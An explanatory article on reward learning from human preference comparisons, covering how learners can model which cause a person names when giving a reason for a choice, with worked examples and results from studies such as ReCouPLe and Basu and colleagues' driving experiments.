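# Which cause a person names when explaining a choice, and how reward learners should model it

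## Reward learning and the reasons people give

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system infers what a person wants from what the person chooses, shows or says. The system learns a reward function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and engineers then train a robot or chatbot to bring about outcomes with high scores. They use this method when a goal is hard to write down. As Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a robot that minimises travel time may pass uncomfortably close to people, even though nobody wanted it to.

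A reward learner gets much of its evidence from comparisons, in which a person sees two options and picks the better one. Some reward learners also ask for the reason. A choice usually has several causes, but people usually name only one or two, so a learner that uses reasons also needs to model how people select the cause they name.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

In the simplest version the reward is linear. Engineers describe each option by a list of features, which are measurable properties, and each feature has a weight, the amount that one unit of it counts in the person's reward. The reward of an option A is the sum of its features times their weights:

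R(A) = w₁f₁(A) + w₂f₂(A) + … + wₙfₙ(A)

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, described driving styles with seven features, including the car's speed, its distance to other cars and its alignment with the road. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, used a language model to turn each option into 4,096 numbers before narrowing the description down. In both cases, the learner can compute the features but has to infer the weights.

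People do not always pick the option with the higher reward, so the learner also needs a rule for their slips. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The probability that the person picks A depends only on the gap R(A) − R(B). It is 50 per cent when the gap is 0, about 73 per cent when the gap is 1, and about 88 per cent when the gap is 2. If the reward is linear, the gap is a sum with one term per feature. Each term is the feature's weight times the difference in the feature's value between A and B. If the person picks A, that term is the feature's contribution to the choice. Learning means finding weights that make the recorded choices probable.

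### Why comparisons leave the reward ambiguous

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, illustrate a weakness of learning from choices alone with a robot arm that has to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison, the person sees a large red box and a small blue one, and prefers the large red one. If size is scored as 1 for large and 0 for small, and colour as 1 for red and 0 for blue, the difference in reward between the boxes is always the size weight plus the colour weight, so a learner can infer only that sum from the choices. A person with weights (2, 0), who cares only about size, picks the large red box 88 per cent of the time, as do a person with weights (0, 2), who cares only about colour, and a person with weights (1, 1), who cares equally about both. If the choice is instead between a large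 blue box and a small red one, the first person picks the large box 88 per cent of the time, the second 12 per cent and the third 50 per cent.

Hwang and colleagues built a simulated version with cubes. A reward function they fitted to comparisons alone ranked 98 per cent of new pairs correctly as long as the larger cube stayed red. When they swapped the colours, accuracy fell to 54 per cent. For a learner that used camera images, accuracy fell from 83 to 17 per cent.

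More data of the same kind may not fix this. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used more than 52,000 comparisons for each of several simulated robot tasks. In one task, a robot had to feed a patient with a spoon. The learned reward agreed with 97.6 per cent of the test comparisons, but a robot that optimised it succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts, compared with 99 per cent for a robot that optimised the true reward. Most of the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, and the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the head.

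The trouble comes from which pairs the person saw, because comparisons can reveal much more about the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that unlimited comparisons between all possible stretches of behaviour determine the reward, except for events that can never happen, provided that people err exactly as the Bradley-Terry model describes. The errors are useful because how often a person picks the worse option shows how much the two options differ in reward. If the person compares only complete courses of action, some ambiguity in the reward remains, but according to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), the comparisons still determine the best policy so long as the person can observe everything.

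In the box example, enough comparisons of a large blue box with a small red one would separate the effects of size and color, but engineers cannot always arrange such comparisons. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note that the properties of chatbot answers tend to be correlated. Complete answers are rarely succinct, and answers on professional topics tend to have a formal tone. When two features always occur together, nobody can use the choices to separate their effects.

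### What a stated reason adds

A reason can replace the missing comparison. If the person says that they prefer the box because it is large, the weights (2, 0) immediately become more probable than (0, 2). Hwang and colleagues attached the sentence "the cube is larger" to their simulated comparisons. Learners that trained on two tasks together reached 82 per cent accuracy on the picking task with swapped colours when given reasons, and 60 per cent without. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, accuracy was 78 per cent.

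There is also some evidence from people. Basu and colleagues had ten students answer 20 plain comparisons of driving styles and 20 more that also asked "which feature is most responsible" for the preference. The students later preferred the driving learned from the second set 74 per cent of the time. The reasons may not explain all of this result, because the program also chose different pairs for the second set. Those pairs had fewer differences between the options and may have been easier to judge.

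Large numbers of written reasons are now available. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a collection of 233,319 comparisons of chatbot answers, and annotators explained their choice in 44 per cent of them. One annotator liked an answer for its "measured advice and recognizing each child develops at their own pace". Length, tone and layout may also have influenced the choice, but it is hard to tell what it means that the annotator didn't mention them.

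### The selection model

In the cube simulation, size was the only thing that mattered, so the reason given was the only cause. Ordinary choices often have several causes. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Small classes and the liberal arts focus probably influenced the student, while Brown's earlier place in the alphabet probably did not. Cost and distance from home may also have played a part. Every feature difference that influenced the choice is a cause of it. If a relative asks why and the student says "small classes", a learner's conclusion about cost should depend on how likely the student would have been to mention cost if it had mattered.

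A selection model is a rule that supplies such probabilities. Write s(j | w, A, B) for the probability that a person with weights w, who has chosen A over B, names reason j. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of the weights in one line:

P(w | choice, reason j) ∝ P(w) × P(A over B | w) × s(j | w, A, B)

P(w) is the prior probability of the weights, the middle factor is the Bradley-Terry model, and the last factor is the selection model. (The sign ∝ means that the product must still be divided by a constant to make the probabilities add up to 1.) If people named size equally often whatever their weights, the last factor would be the same for all weights, and the reason would carry no information about the weights.

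The box example shows how much this factor matters. Suppose the only possible weights are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), each with probability one third. The person's choice of the large red box does not change these probabilities. Now the person says "because it is large". This rules out someone who cares only about colour. Someone who cares only about size would give this reason, so the remaining two probabilities depend on how likely someone who cares about both is to give it.

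| How often a person with weights (1, 1) names size | Probability of (2, 0) | Probability of (1, 1) | Predicted chance of preferring a large blue box to a small red one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Half the time | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| One time in ten | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.85 |

Many learners contain a selection model that their designers never described as one. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which features mattered and treat every unmentioned feature as irrelevant. They then generate extra comparisons by swapping the two options' values on the unmentioned features and keeping the preference the same. This is sound if people list every feature that mattered, in which case a person with weights (1, 1) would never name size alone. Nayak and colleagues let people tick several tags, such as "smoothness" or "safe clearance",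 for 350 comparisons of robot paths. They train a network to predict both the ticked and the unticked tags from the preferred path, without using the rejected one.

Other designs make different assumptions about the reasons people give. The stricter of Hwang and colleagues' two methods pushes the learner to explain the whole preference by the named reason, and they acknowledge assuming that reasons are reliable. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, treat a reason as a sign of how strong the preference is. In one setting they suggest, an ordinary preference enters the training data as 0.75 and a preference based on safety as 1. Basu and colleagues explicitly model how people select which feature to name, and in their model the feature with the largest contribution is the most likely answer.

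### Feedback as a choice from a set

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general recipe for turning human feedback into evidence about a reward. Treat whatever the person did as a pick from a set C of things they could have done, and assume that they picked the best one, apart from some noise. Because only a robot's behaviour has a reward, the recipe also needs a grounding ψ, which translates each member of the set into behaviour. The probability of the pick c is then

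P(c | R, C) = exp(β·R(ψ(c))) / the sum of exp(β·R(ψ(c′))) over every c′ in C

where a higher β stands for a person who errs less. In a comparison, C holds the two options, each option stands for itself, and β = 1 gives back the Bradley-Terry model. A person who presses a robot's off switch picks from a set of two, pressing and doing nothing. Pressing stands for the robot staying where it is, and doing nothing stands for the robot carrying on. The instruction "avoid the rug" is a pick from all the instructions that the person might have given, and it stands for all the paths that keep off the rug.

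When the feedback is a reason, C is the set of reasons the person could have given, and someone has to define it. Basu and colleagues use the seven driving features, plus "I don't know" in some trials. Nayak and colleagues use every combination of their tags. If people type freely, C includes any sentence, even one about facts that are missing from the learner's features. The set affects what an answer means. If a screen offers only the buttons "size" and "colour", a person who cares about both has to leave one out, so the answer "size" reveals little about colour. If the screen also offers "both", the same answer is strong evidence that colour did not matter. Jeon and colleagues warn that when nobody observes the set, the learner may get it wrong and infer a worse reward.

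Explanations are harder to ground, because a box has a reward but the sentence "because it is large" has none. One could ground the sentence in all large boxes, much as an instruction is grounded in the paths that obey it. The model would then predict that the person names whatever makes a box good in general, regardless of which box they turned down. Basu and colleagues instead score a reason by how much the feature contributed to the particular choice. Both versions assume that people pick the best reason, apart from noise, so both need a standard for comparing reasons. The person's liking for large boxes doesn't settle that standard, since they might name the cause that weighed most or the one that their listener could not have guessed.

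### Causing, naming and knowing

What caused the choice, which cause the person names, and whether the person knows the causes are separate questions. What caused the choice depends on what the person would have chosen if the options had been different, for example whether they would still have taken the large box if it had been blue. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat preference data in this way, with the options as the treatment in an experiment and the preference as the outcome. Two people with the same weights, choosing between the same boxes, may name different causes, and both may be telling the truth.

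Knowledge of the causes can fail even in a person who hides nothing. Someone who likes red without noticing it will say "size" in good faith. The selection model above depends on w, the weights that really drive the choice, and in its simple form it takes self-knowledge for granted. To drop that assumption, let b stand for the weights that the person believes they have, and average over the possible beliefs:

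s(j | w, A, B) = the sum of P(b | w) × s(j | b, A, B) over every b

The learner makes the same update from a single answer whether the person left colour out or never noticed its influence, since only the answer's total probability enters the update. But the distinction affects what the learner should ask next. If asked "Did the colour matter too?", a person who merely left it out will answer truthfully, while a person who never noticed its influence will sincerely say "no".

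Wojtowicz and colleagues tried something close to this follow-up question. Their system showed people the three features that seemed to stand out most in each choice, and people confirmed or removed each one. For moral dilemmas, the answers improved predictions of further choices by 4.5 percentage points. For films, they brought no improvement, although participants preferred the profiles built from their answers. Poor self-knowledge could explain the result for films, but so could the method's crude way of turning a confirmation into a weight.

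## Naming the feature with the largest advantage

One way to compare reasons is by how much each counted in the choice. A student who picks Brown mainly for its small classes would then usually say "small classes", and would mention the liberal arts focus less often because it mattered less. Teso, Dragone and Passerini (2016) built this idea into a recommendation program in *Coactive Critiquing*. The user corrects a suggestion, for example by swapping Central Park for the Museum of Modern Art in a trip to New York, and the program sometimes prompts the user to explain why the new version is better. Ideally, the user names whatever explains most of the gain, but the program still works if the user can name at least one thing that made a significant difference.

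Later researchers turned the idea into a selection model by giving every possible reason a probability. They have published two formulas, which treat the chosen option's drawbacks very differently.

### Two formulas

Basu and colleagues wrote the older formula for their study of driving styles. Let dⱼ be the difference between the two options in feature j, and wⱼ the feature's weight. The probability that the person names feature j is

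P(j) = exp(β·wⱼ·|dⱼ|) / the sum of exp(β·wₖ·|dₖ|) over every feature k

This calculation is a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The Bradley-Terry model is a softmax over two options, and here the softmax covers the list of features. The noise parameter β works as it does for choices, so at β = 0 people name a feature at random.

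The vertical bars remove the sign of the difference, so the formula gives the same result whichever option had more of the feature. Basu and colleagues also treat the choice and the reason as independent, given the weights, so someone may pick the worse drive by mistake and still correctly report which feature mattered most. The researchers mention, but do not adopt, an alternative in which people name only features that favoured the option they picked.

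Hwang and colleagues keep the sign in their work on ReCouPLe, their method for learning from reasons. They subtract the rejected option's value from the chosen option's value, which gives

P(j) = exp(wⱼ·dⱼ) / the sum of exp(wₖ·dₖ) over every feature k

Under advantage-weighted selection, the probability that a person names a feature grows exponentially with the feature's contribution, wⱼ·dⱼ, so people almost never name a feature that counted heavily against the option they chose. The formula has no noise parameter, which amounts to setting β to 1. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) had already used the same formula in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* to simulate remarks such as "move farther from the stove". In their version, the best possible movement replaces the chosen option, and the movement the robot has just shown replaces the rejected one.

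### Two flats

Suppose a tenant picks flat A over flat B. Flat A costs 200 euros a month less, and each euro saved counts 0.01 in the tenant's reward, so rent contributes 2. The commute is 15 minutes shorter at 0.1 a minute, which contributes 1.5, and a balcony adds 1. But A is also 20 square metres smaller, and at 0.2 per square metre size contributes −4. Fire safety has a weight of 5, but the flats are equally safe, so it contributes 0. The contributions add up to 0.5, and a tenant with these weights would pick A 62 per cent of the time. With the noise parameter at 1, the formulas give these probabilities for the stated reason:

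| Feature | Contribution to choosing A | Signed rule | Absolute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 2 | 0.473 | 0.105 |
| Commute | 1.5 | 0.287 | 0.064 |
| Balcony | 1 | 0.174 | 0.039 |
| Fire safety | 0 | 0.064 | 0.014 |
| Size | −4 | 0.001 | 0.778 |

Under the absolute rule, the tenant will most likely say "size", even though size favoured the flat they turned down. That would be a strange answer to "Why did you take A?" but a sensible one to "What mattered most when you compared the flats?", because size made the biggest difference in either direction. Basu and colleagues asked which feature was most responsible for the difference in preference, which people could interpret as either question. The wording of the question therefore affects which formula better models the answer.

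The signed rule fits an ordinary "why" question, but under it the reasons people give carry very little information about drawbacks. A tenant with the weights above says "the rent" with probability 0.473, and would say it with probability 0.445 if size made no difference. The answer "the rent" therefore gives a learner almost no evidence about whether size counted against the flat, and the learner has to infer that from other choices.

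The tenant values fire safety highly, but it did not decide this choice because the flats do not differ in it. A flat that scored one point worse on safety would lose 5, more than any other feature adds or takes away in the example. The tenant still has little reason to mention safety. A learner that uses either formula infers nothing about the safety weight from the tenant's silence, because both formulas multiply that weight by a difference of 0. A learner that treats unnamed features as irrelevant would wrongly push the weight towards 0.

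The absolute rule's probabilities also depend on how the features are coded. The table codes every feature so that more of it is better, with rent as money saved. If engineers instead enter rent as euros paid, with a weight of −0.01, the formula as printed gives rent a score of −2, and its probability falls from 0.105 to 0.002, even though the tenant hasn't changed.

This matters most for features that some people like and others dislike. One driving feature increases with the car's speed, and a nervous passenger may have a negative weight for it. If that passenger picks the slower drive and gives "speed" as the reason, the printed formula treats the answer as evidence that they like speed. When Basu and colleagues fitted the noise parameter to people's answers, they took the absolute value of the whole product, including the weight. This removes the problem because the learner then infers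 only that speed mattered from the reason, and infers the direction from the choice. The signed rule also avoids the problem, because reversing a feature's scale changes the sign of both the weight and the difference, leaving the contribution unchanged.

### The scale of the reward and the list of features

If all the tenant's weights were ten times as large, the tenant would rank every flat in the same order, but the probability of naming the rent under the signed rule would rise from 0.473 to 0.993. If the weights were a tenth as large, that probability would fall to 0.237, and the tenant would name size, the flat's main drawback, 13 per cent of the time.

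In the Bradley-Terry model, a larger reward scale means that a person chooses more consistently. If the naming rule has no noise parameter of its own, the same scale also determines how consistently the person names the feature with the largest advantage. This implies that people who rarely slip when they choose also rarely mention a secondary reason, and there is no obvious basis for expecting that. A tenant could pick the better flat every time and still say "the balcony" to one friend and "the rent" to another. A separate β for reasons removes this assumption but adds one more number to estimate.

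Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that estimating the rationality parameter β can improve reward learning. They note that engineers often leave β at 1 or use one value for every kind of feedback. In simulated navigation tasks, they instead estimated β from a short calibration, in which the person gives feedback based on a reward the learner already knows. With noisy feedback, this estimate worked much better than the default and nearly as well as the true value. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. They proved that when a person gives a suboptimal answer, the probability of that answer under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

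The same arithmetic applies to reasons as to demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. If the tenant says "the balcony", the signed rule with β = 1 gives that answer a probability of 0.174 under the true weights. With β = 5 the probability is 0.006, and the learner will shift toward other weights that make the balcony more important.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give each feature its own noise parameter, which is 0 when the person paid no attention to the feature. They apply these parameters to comparisons. A selection model could use them for features that people weigh but seldom mention.

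The softmax is also sensitive to how engineers list the features. It gives every feature that does not differ between the options a score of exp(0) = 1, so it never rules such a feature out. If the learner's description of the flats contains 20 more features on which A and B are equal, the probability of "the rent" drops from 0.473 to 0.208, and the tenant now names, 59 per cent of the time, a feature that does not differ. Splitting a feature has a similar effect. If the description lists the basic rent and the service charge separately, with a contribution of 1 each, the commute becomes the most likely reason, although the tenant saves as much money as before.

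Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, showed that the softmax mispredicts people's choices between paths when some of the paths are similar. They trace the formula to Luce's choice axiom, under which an option's probability is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. When participants could pass an obstacle by one path on the left or one on the right, 47.5 per cent went left. Other participants had the same path on the left and three similar ones on the right. The softmax predicted that 23 per cent of them would go left, but 41 per cent did. Bobu and colleagues predict people's behaviour more accurately by discounting options that resemble each other. Nobody has run this experiment on reasons, but a list that contains "rent", "price" and "cost" could lead to the same error, and the same correction would be easy to add.

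### What the rule gives a learner

Despite these problems, the rule has several advantages. It needs only the features and weights that the learner already uses, plus at most one noise parameter. It fits the recipe of Jeon and colleagues and supplies a standard for comparing reasons, which the recipe leaves open. The learner can evaluate the formula in one pass through the features and use the result directly in Bayes' rule.

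The rule also ties reasons to weights closely enough to undo the ambiguity of choices. Under the signed rule, the ratio between the probabilities of two reasons depends only on the gap between their contributions:

P(j) / P(k) = exp(wⱼ·dⱼ − wₖ·dₖ)

If a large number of tenants share the weights in the example and face the same two flats, 62 per cent take A, which shows only that the contributions add up to 0.5. But those who take A name rent 1.65 times as often as the commute, and the logarithm of 1.65 is 0.5, so rent contributes 0.5 more than the commute. By the same method, rent contributes 1 more than the balcony, 2 more than fire safety and 6 more than size. If rent contributes x, the total is 5x − 9.5. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives x = 2, and the other four contributions follow. With the tenants' answers, all five contributions can be calculated from a single pair of flats, which is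 impossible from choices alone. In practice the estimate for size would be poor, because only about one tenant in 850 would name it, and the whole calculation depends on the tenants following the rule.

Asking people for the weights directly would be simpler if they could supply them. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) asked users to rank features by importance and compared the rankings with the weights its system had learned. It concluded that people find it much harder to specify weights than rankings. Giving a reason requires even less than ranking, since the person only has to name one feature.

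Teso and colleagues identify another benefit, which arises when the learner's list of features is incomplete. They prove an upper limit on the average regret, which is how far the value of the learner's suggestions falls short of the value of the best option. One term in that limit is the total contribution of the features missing from the list. When the user names the missing feature with the largest contribution, the learner adds it to the list, which reduces that term more than adding any other missing feature would.

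Finally, a rule that predicts answers helps the learner choose its questions. For each possible question, Basu and colleagues' program calculates the probability of each answer and how much that answer would narrow down the weights. It then asks the question expected to narrow them down most.

### Tests of the absolute rule

Basu and colleagues began with simulated drivers. The seven features were speed, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, keeping to the centre of the lane, staying away from the edge of the road, using the right lane and not reversing. The program chose up to 40 questions from a pool of 7,000, and they repeated the simulation for 20 sets of true weights. When the drivers answered without error, the learner that also received reasons assigned significantly more probability to the true weights than the learner that received only comparisons. The driving it produced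 also lost less reward, as measured by the true weights.

To make the simulated drivers more realistic, Basu and colleagues ran a pilot with a few people and fitted the noise parameters to their answers. β was 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with a feature question. At these values, if one drive is better by 0.5, people pick it 69 per cent of the time in a plain comparison and 94 per cent of the time with a feature question. The researchers had not expected this difference. The pairs with a feature question may have been easier, but participants thought the question helped them compare the drives. If they were right, asking for a reason also affects which drive people choose.

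The fitted β for the reasons was 3.8. At that value, people name a feature 6.7 times as often as another whose score is 0.5 lower. This suggests that people's answers followed the scores to some extent. But the pilot was small, and the researchers fitted no other selection model for comparison, so the result is weak evidence that people follow this rule in particular.

The simulations used a more cautious β of 2.5, and the reasons still improved learning when the drivers made mistakes. Part of this gain may come from the comparisons, because the researchers also gave comparisons a different noise level when a feature question accompanied them. In a further test, they kept the learner's assumed β at 2.5 and varied the accuracy of the drivers' reasons. Results ranged from about the level of comparisons alone, when drivers named features at random, to the level of error-free answers. The method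 therefore tolerated some error in the assumed noise level of the reasons. But in every run the drivers named features by the same formula that the learner assumed, so the simulations did not test what happens when people use a different one.

Basu and colleagues also let drivers answer "I don't know". A simulated driver gives this answer when no feature stands out, meaning that the probability of each of the seven features is within 0.066 of 0.143, the value if all were equally likely. For one set of true weights, allowing this answer raised the probability of the true weights after 40 questions from 0.012 to 0.016, and the probability of weights close to them from 0.6 to 0.8.

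When the program also accounted for possible skips in choosing its questions, the two figures fell to 0.003 and 0.23, about as poor as with no reasons. Basu and colleagues suspect that the method for choosing questions worked badly with this more accurate model of the drivers. The program also lost information by ignoring the reason part whenever a driver skipped it, since under the rule "I don't know" is evidence that the features had similar scores.

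The ten students in the main study could skip feature questions too. They rated the driving learned with reasons higher for matching what they wanted and for combining safety and efficiency. They rated the usefulness of the feature questions 5.8 on a seven-point scale. These results support asking people for reasons, but they provide less support for the absolute rule, because the study had no third condition in which a learner used the same answers with a different selection model.

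### How ReCouPLe uses a reason

Hwang and colleagues used the signed rule to simulate reasons, but their learner, ReCouPLe, does not contain it. ReCouPLe represents the reason as a direction in space and tries to explain the preference along that direction, without calculating how likely a person was to name that reason instead of another.

The method uses a language model to convert the task description, for example "pick up larger cube to target sphere", into an embedding θ, and the stated reason into an embedding ψ. An embedding is a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A second network, the encoder, turns a recorded movement τ into a list φ(τ) of the same length. To get the reward, φ(τ)·θ, the method multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Training changes only the encoder.

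ReCouPLe then splits the movement's embedding into a part that points along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ∥ = ((φ·ψ) / (ψ·ψ))·ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ. Suppose, for example, that every embedding has two entries, with the reason at (1, 0) and the task at (1, 1). The encoder places the preferred movement A at (3, 1) and the rejected movement B at (1, 2), so their rewards are 4 and 3. The reason's part of the reward, r∥, is 3 for A and 1 for B, so it favours A by 2. The remainder, r⊥, is 1 for A and 2 for B, so it favours B by 1.

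Training adjusts the encoder to reduce three penalties. One applies the Bradley-Terry model to r∥ alone, so that the stated reason has to predict the preference on its own. Another keeps r∥ below a set share of the total, because otherwise the encoder could satisfy the method by putting the whole reward in the reason's direction. The remaining penalty has two variants, which make different assumptions about what the person left out.

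The equality variant penalises the squared difference in r⊥ between the two movements, which is (1 − 2)² = 1 in the example. It assumes that the unmentioned features add up to the same total for both options. These features may still matter in other comparisons, and even in this one if they cancel out. With the flats, a tenant who says "the rent" leaves out the commute, the balcony and the difference in size, which together contribute −1.5. The equality variant would push this figure towards 0.

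The inequality variant only requires that the reason's part favour the chosen option by more than the remainder does. In the small example, it compares 2 with −1, so the penalty is small. It also applies the ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the total reward. Hwang and colleagues recommend this variant when people have many possible reasons and the options differ in several ways.

Even the looser variant requires more than the signed rule implies. If the two flats were the same size, rent would contribute 2, and the commute and balcony together 2.5. Rent would still be the most likely reason under the signed rule, but the inequality variant would penalise the true weights because rent does not outweigh everything else combined. A learner trained this way will tend to overestimate the weights of the features people name.

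### What ReCouPLe achieved

In the cube simulation, each task had 1,000 comparisons. The task description contained the word "larger", so even a learner without reasons had a hint about size. Hwang and colleagues compared both variants with a learner that ignored the reasons, and with an adaptation of Peng and colleagues' method that scores movements along the reason's direction without splitting the reward. To test transfer, they used simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves a puck. They trained the learners on pushing the puck, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it past a wall to a goal, with 2,000 comparisons for each task. They then tested the learners on lifting the puck to a goal with no wall, a task for which they gave no comparisons.

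| Learner | Picking up a cube, colours swapped | Placing a cube, colours swapped | Lifting the puck, new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 60% | 82% | 55% |
| Reasons, without splitting the reward | 62% | 80% | 55% |
| ReCouPLe, equality variant | 82% | 94% | 66% |
| ReCouPLe, inequality variant | 63% | 81% | 63% |

The figures are the percentages of new pairs each learner ranked correctly, and the cube columns come from training on two tasks together. With the cubes, the equality variant did far better than the others. Its strict assumption was close to the truth there, because only size mattered. When Hwang and colleagues removed the penalty on the remainder, average accuracy with swapped colours fell from 87 to 73 per cent, so the benefit depends heavily on what the learner assumes about the unstated part of the reward.

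Results were more mixed when the learners trained on four tasks. The equality variant still did better than the learner without reasons at picking (77 per cent against 71) but worse at pulling (86 per cent against 91). Reasons helped more when the learners used camera images. With images and four tasks, both variants ranked 96 per cent of the picking comparisons correctly after the colour swap, compared with 53 per cent for the learner without reasons.

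ReCouPLe also gained more from extra comparisons than the learner without reasons did. As the number of comparisons per task rose from 200 to 2,000, the equality variant's accuracy at picking with swapped colours rose from 73 to 91 per cent, while the learner without reasons went from 57 to 69. Replacing the sentence "the cube is larger" with 16 paraphrases, such as "cube is bigger" and "smaller cube is not picked", raised the equality variant's accuracy from 82 to 87 per cent.

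When Hwang and colleagues removed three quarters of the reasons, the learner used the ordinary Bradley-Terry model for comparisons that had no reason. The equality variant lost only 4 points of accuracy at picking and none at placing. With reasons for half of the comparisons, its accuracy was 77 per cent at picking and 95 per cent at placing. A few reasons were enough in this setting because they were all about the same feature. People with several motives would probably need to explain more of their choices.

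In the puck tasks, the program drew varied reasons from the signed rule, including "lifts puck cleanly" and "clears wall with puck lifted". A reason such as "lifts puck cleanly" applies with or without a wall, so experience from one task could carry over to another. Both variants beat the learner without reasons by 8 points or more on the new task, and robots trained with their rewards also succeeded more often. The 3-point gap between the variants means little, because the test had only 100 pairs.

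A harder test combined varied reasons with a misleading cue. In the training data for the pushing task, good movements always had a blue background and bad ones a grey background. The colours were reversed for pushing past the wall. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds after training, a learner trained on the pushing comparisons without reasons ranked 23 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 79 per cent for the inequality variant and 71 per cent for the equality variant. On the task with the wall, the figures were 11, 90 and 76 per cent. The movements in this test differed in more than one relevant way, and the inequality variant's looser assumption worked better.

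### Reasons from a program and reasons from people

No person supplied a reason in any of these experiments. For the cubes, the researchers attached a reason they knew to be correct. For the puck, a program calculated the contributions from the true reward and sampled a reason with the softmax. The results show that ReCouPLe can use such reasons well, but not whether people would give them.

Hwang and colleagues defend the softmax by appealing to Luce's axiom and economists' models of choice. They argue that people usually cite the dominant factor but sometimes cite a secondary one, so a program that always named the largest contribution would imitate a perfect annotator. This is a reasonable argument for some randomness, but the theories describe how people choose between options. Applying them to how people explain a choice afterwards requires a further assumption.

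Their simulated annotators may also have been closer to perfect than they intended. *Meta-World+* (2025), which documents the puck tasks, gives a reward from 0 to 10 for each time step, and Hwang and colleagues compared stretches of 32 steps. If the contributions entered the softmax on that scale, gaps of 5 or more could have been common. A gap of 5 makes the leading reason 148 times as likely as the next one. The mix of reasons also depended on which movements were collected. When most were poor, the program hardly ever gave reasons about reaching the goal, so the researchers added movements by competent robots.

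Yang and colleagues tested a version of the largest-contribution assumption on people. Their learner treats "move farther from the stove" as a sign that this change would improve the movement more than other changes the person could have asked for. Ten participants trained a robot arm to pick up a spoon, once with such remarks and once with plain comparisons. They rated the behaviour learned from remarks significantly higher over the course of the training, and took 11.3 per cent less time to give each answer. In simulation, the learner did better with the assumption than with the remarks alone, but the simulated people chose their remarks with the signed rule. With real participants, the researchers tested only the complete method, so the advantage could come entirely from the extra information in the remarks rather than from the assumption about why people chose them.

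Nayak and colleagues instead trained on the tags people had ticked, without a selection model. Three annotators then judged the resulting robots without knowing the training method. Adding the tags raised the robot's share of the annotators' votes from 33 to 65 per cent at the lower of two settings for the learned reward's influence, and from 23 to 67 per cent at the higher. Without any tags, a penalty that kept the learned reward small and smooth did at least as well, with 68 and 82 per cent. Using the tags as well as the penalty left the shares almost unchanged, at 67 and 80 per cent.

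## Naming what differs between the chosen and the rejected option

Under the signed rule, the tenant has a 6 per cent chance of explaining the choice of flat A by its fire safety, which would be odd because flat B is just as safe. Many philosophers and psychologists hold that explanations are contrastive, in that people who ask "why P?" usually mean "why P rather than Q?". The alternative Q is called the foil, and a good answer names something that differs between P and Q. Fire safety is the same in both flats, so it cannot explain why the tenant chose A rather than B.

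### How the foil changes the answer

Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, uses the example of a famine in India. A drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years. It doesn't explain why the famine struck India rather than other countries that also had a drought. The better answer to that question is that the government had not stored enough food. The famine had the same causes in both cases, but the explanation changed with the foil.

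In speech, stress often shows which foil the questioner means. "Why did *Adam* eat the apple?" is about Adam as opposed to Eve, and "Why did Adam eat the *apple*?" is about the apple as opposed to other fruit. If the stress is on "eat", the foil might be throwing the apple away. Someone reading the question on a screen usually has to guess the foil.

*Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) traces how philosophers made this idea more exact. Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1980 that every why-question has a topic P and a contrast class, which is a set of alternatives that includes P. The questioner assumes that P is true and the other alternatives are false. In his account, an answer must be true and relevant to the topic, and a separate relation determines what is relevant.

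### The difference condition

Later philosophers tried to derive the standard of relevance from the contrast itself. David Lewis gave the example of his own choice to visit Monash University in Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979, which he explained by saying that Monash had invited him. He also wanted to be among good friends, but he had good friends in both places, so that wish would have been a cause of going to Oxford too. Lewis concluded that an explanation of why P rather than Q should name a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened.

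Lipton found a flaw in this rule. Suppose Oxford had also invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash. Lipton's difference condition therefore compares actual events. A cause of P explains why P happened rather than Q only if the history of not-Q contains no corresponding event. If both universities sent invitations, each invitation has a counterpart, so neither explains the choice.

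Lipton admits that he has no general definition of "corresponding", and that the condition works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. Neither problem is serious for a reward learner that uses comparisons. The person sees two actual options, and each feature of one corresponds to the same feature of the other, as flat A's rent does to flat B's. In a linear reward, a feature meets the condition if its contribution, wⱼ·dⱼ, is positive.

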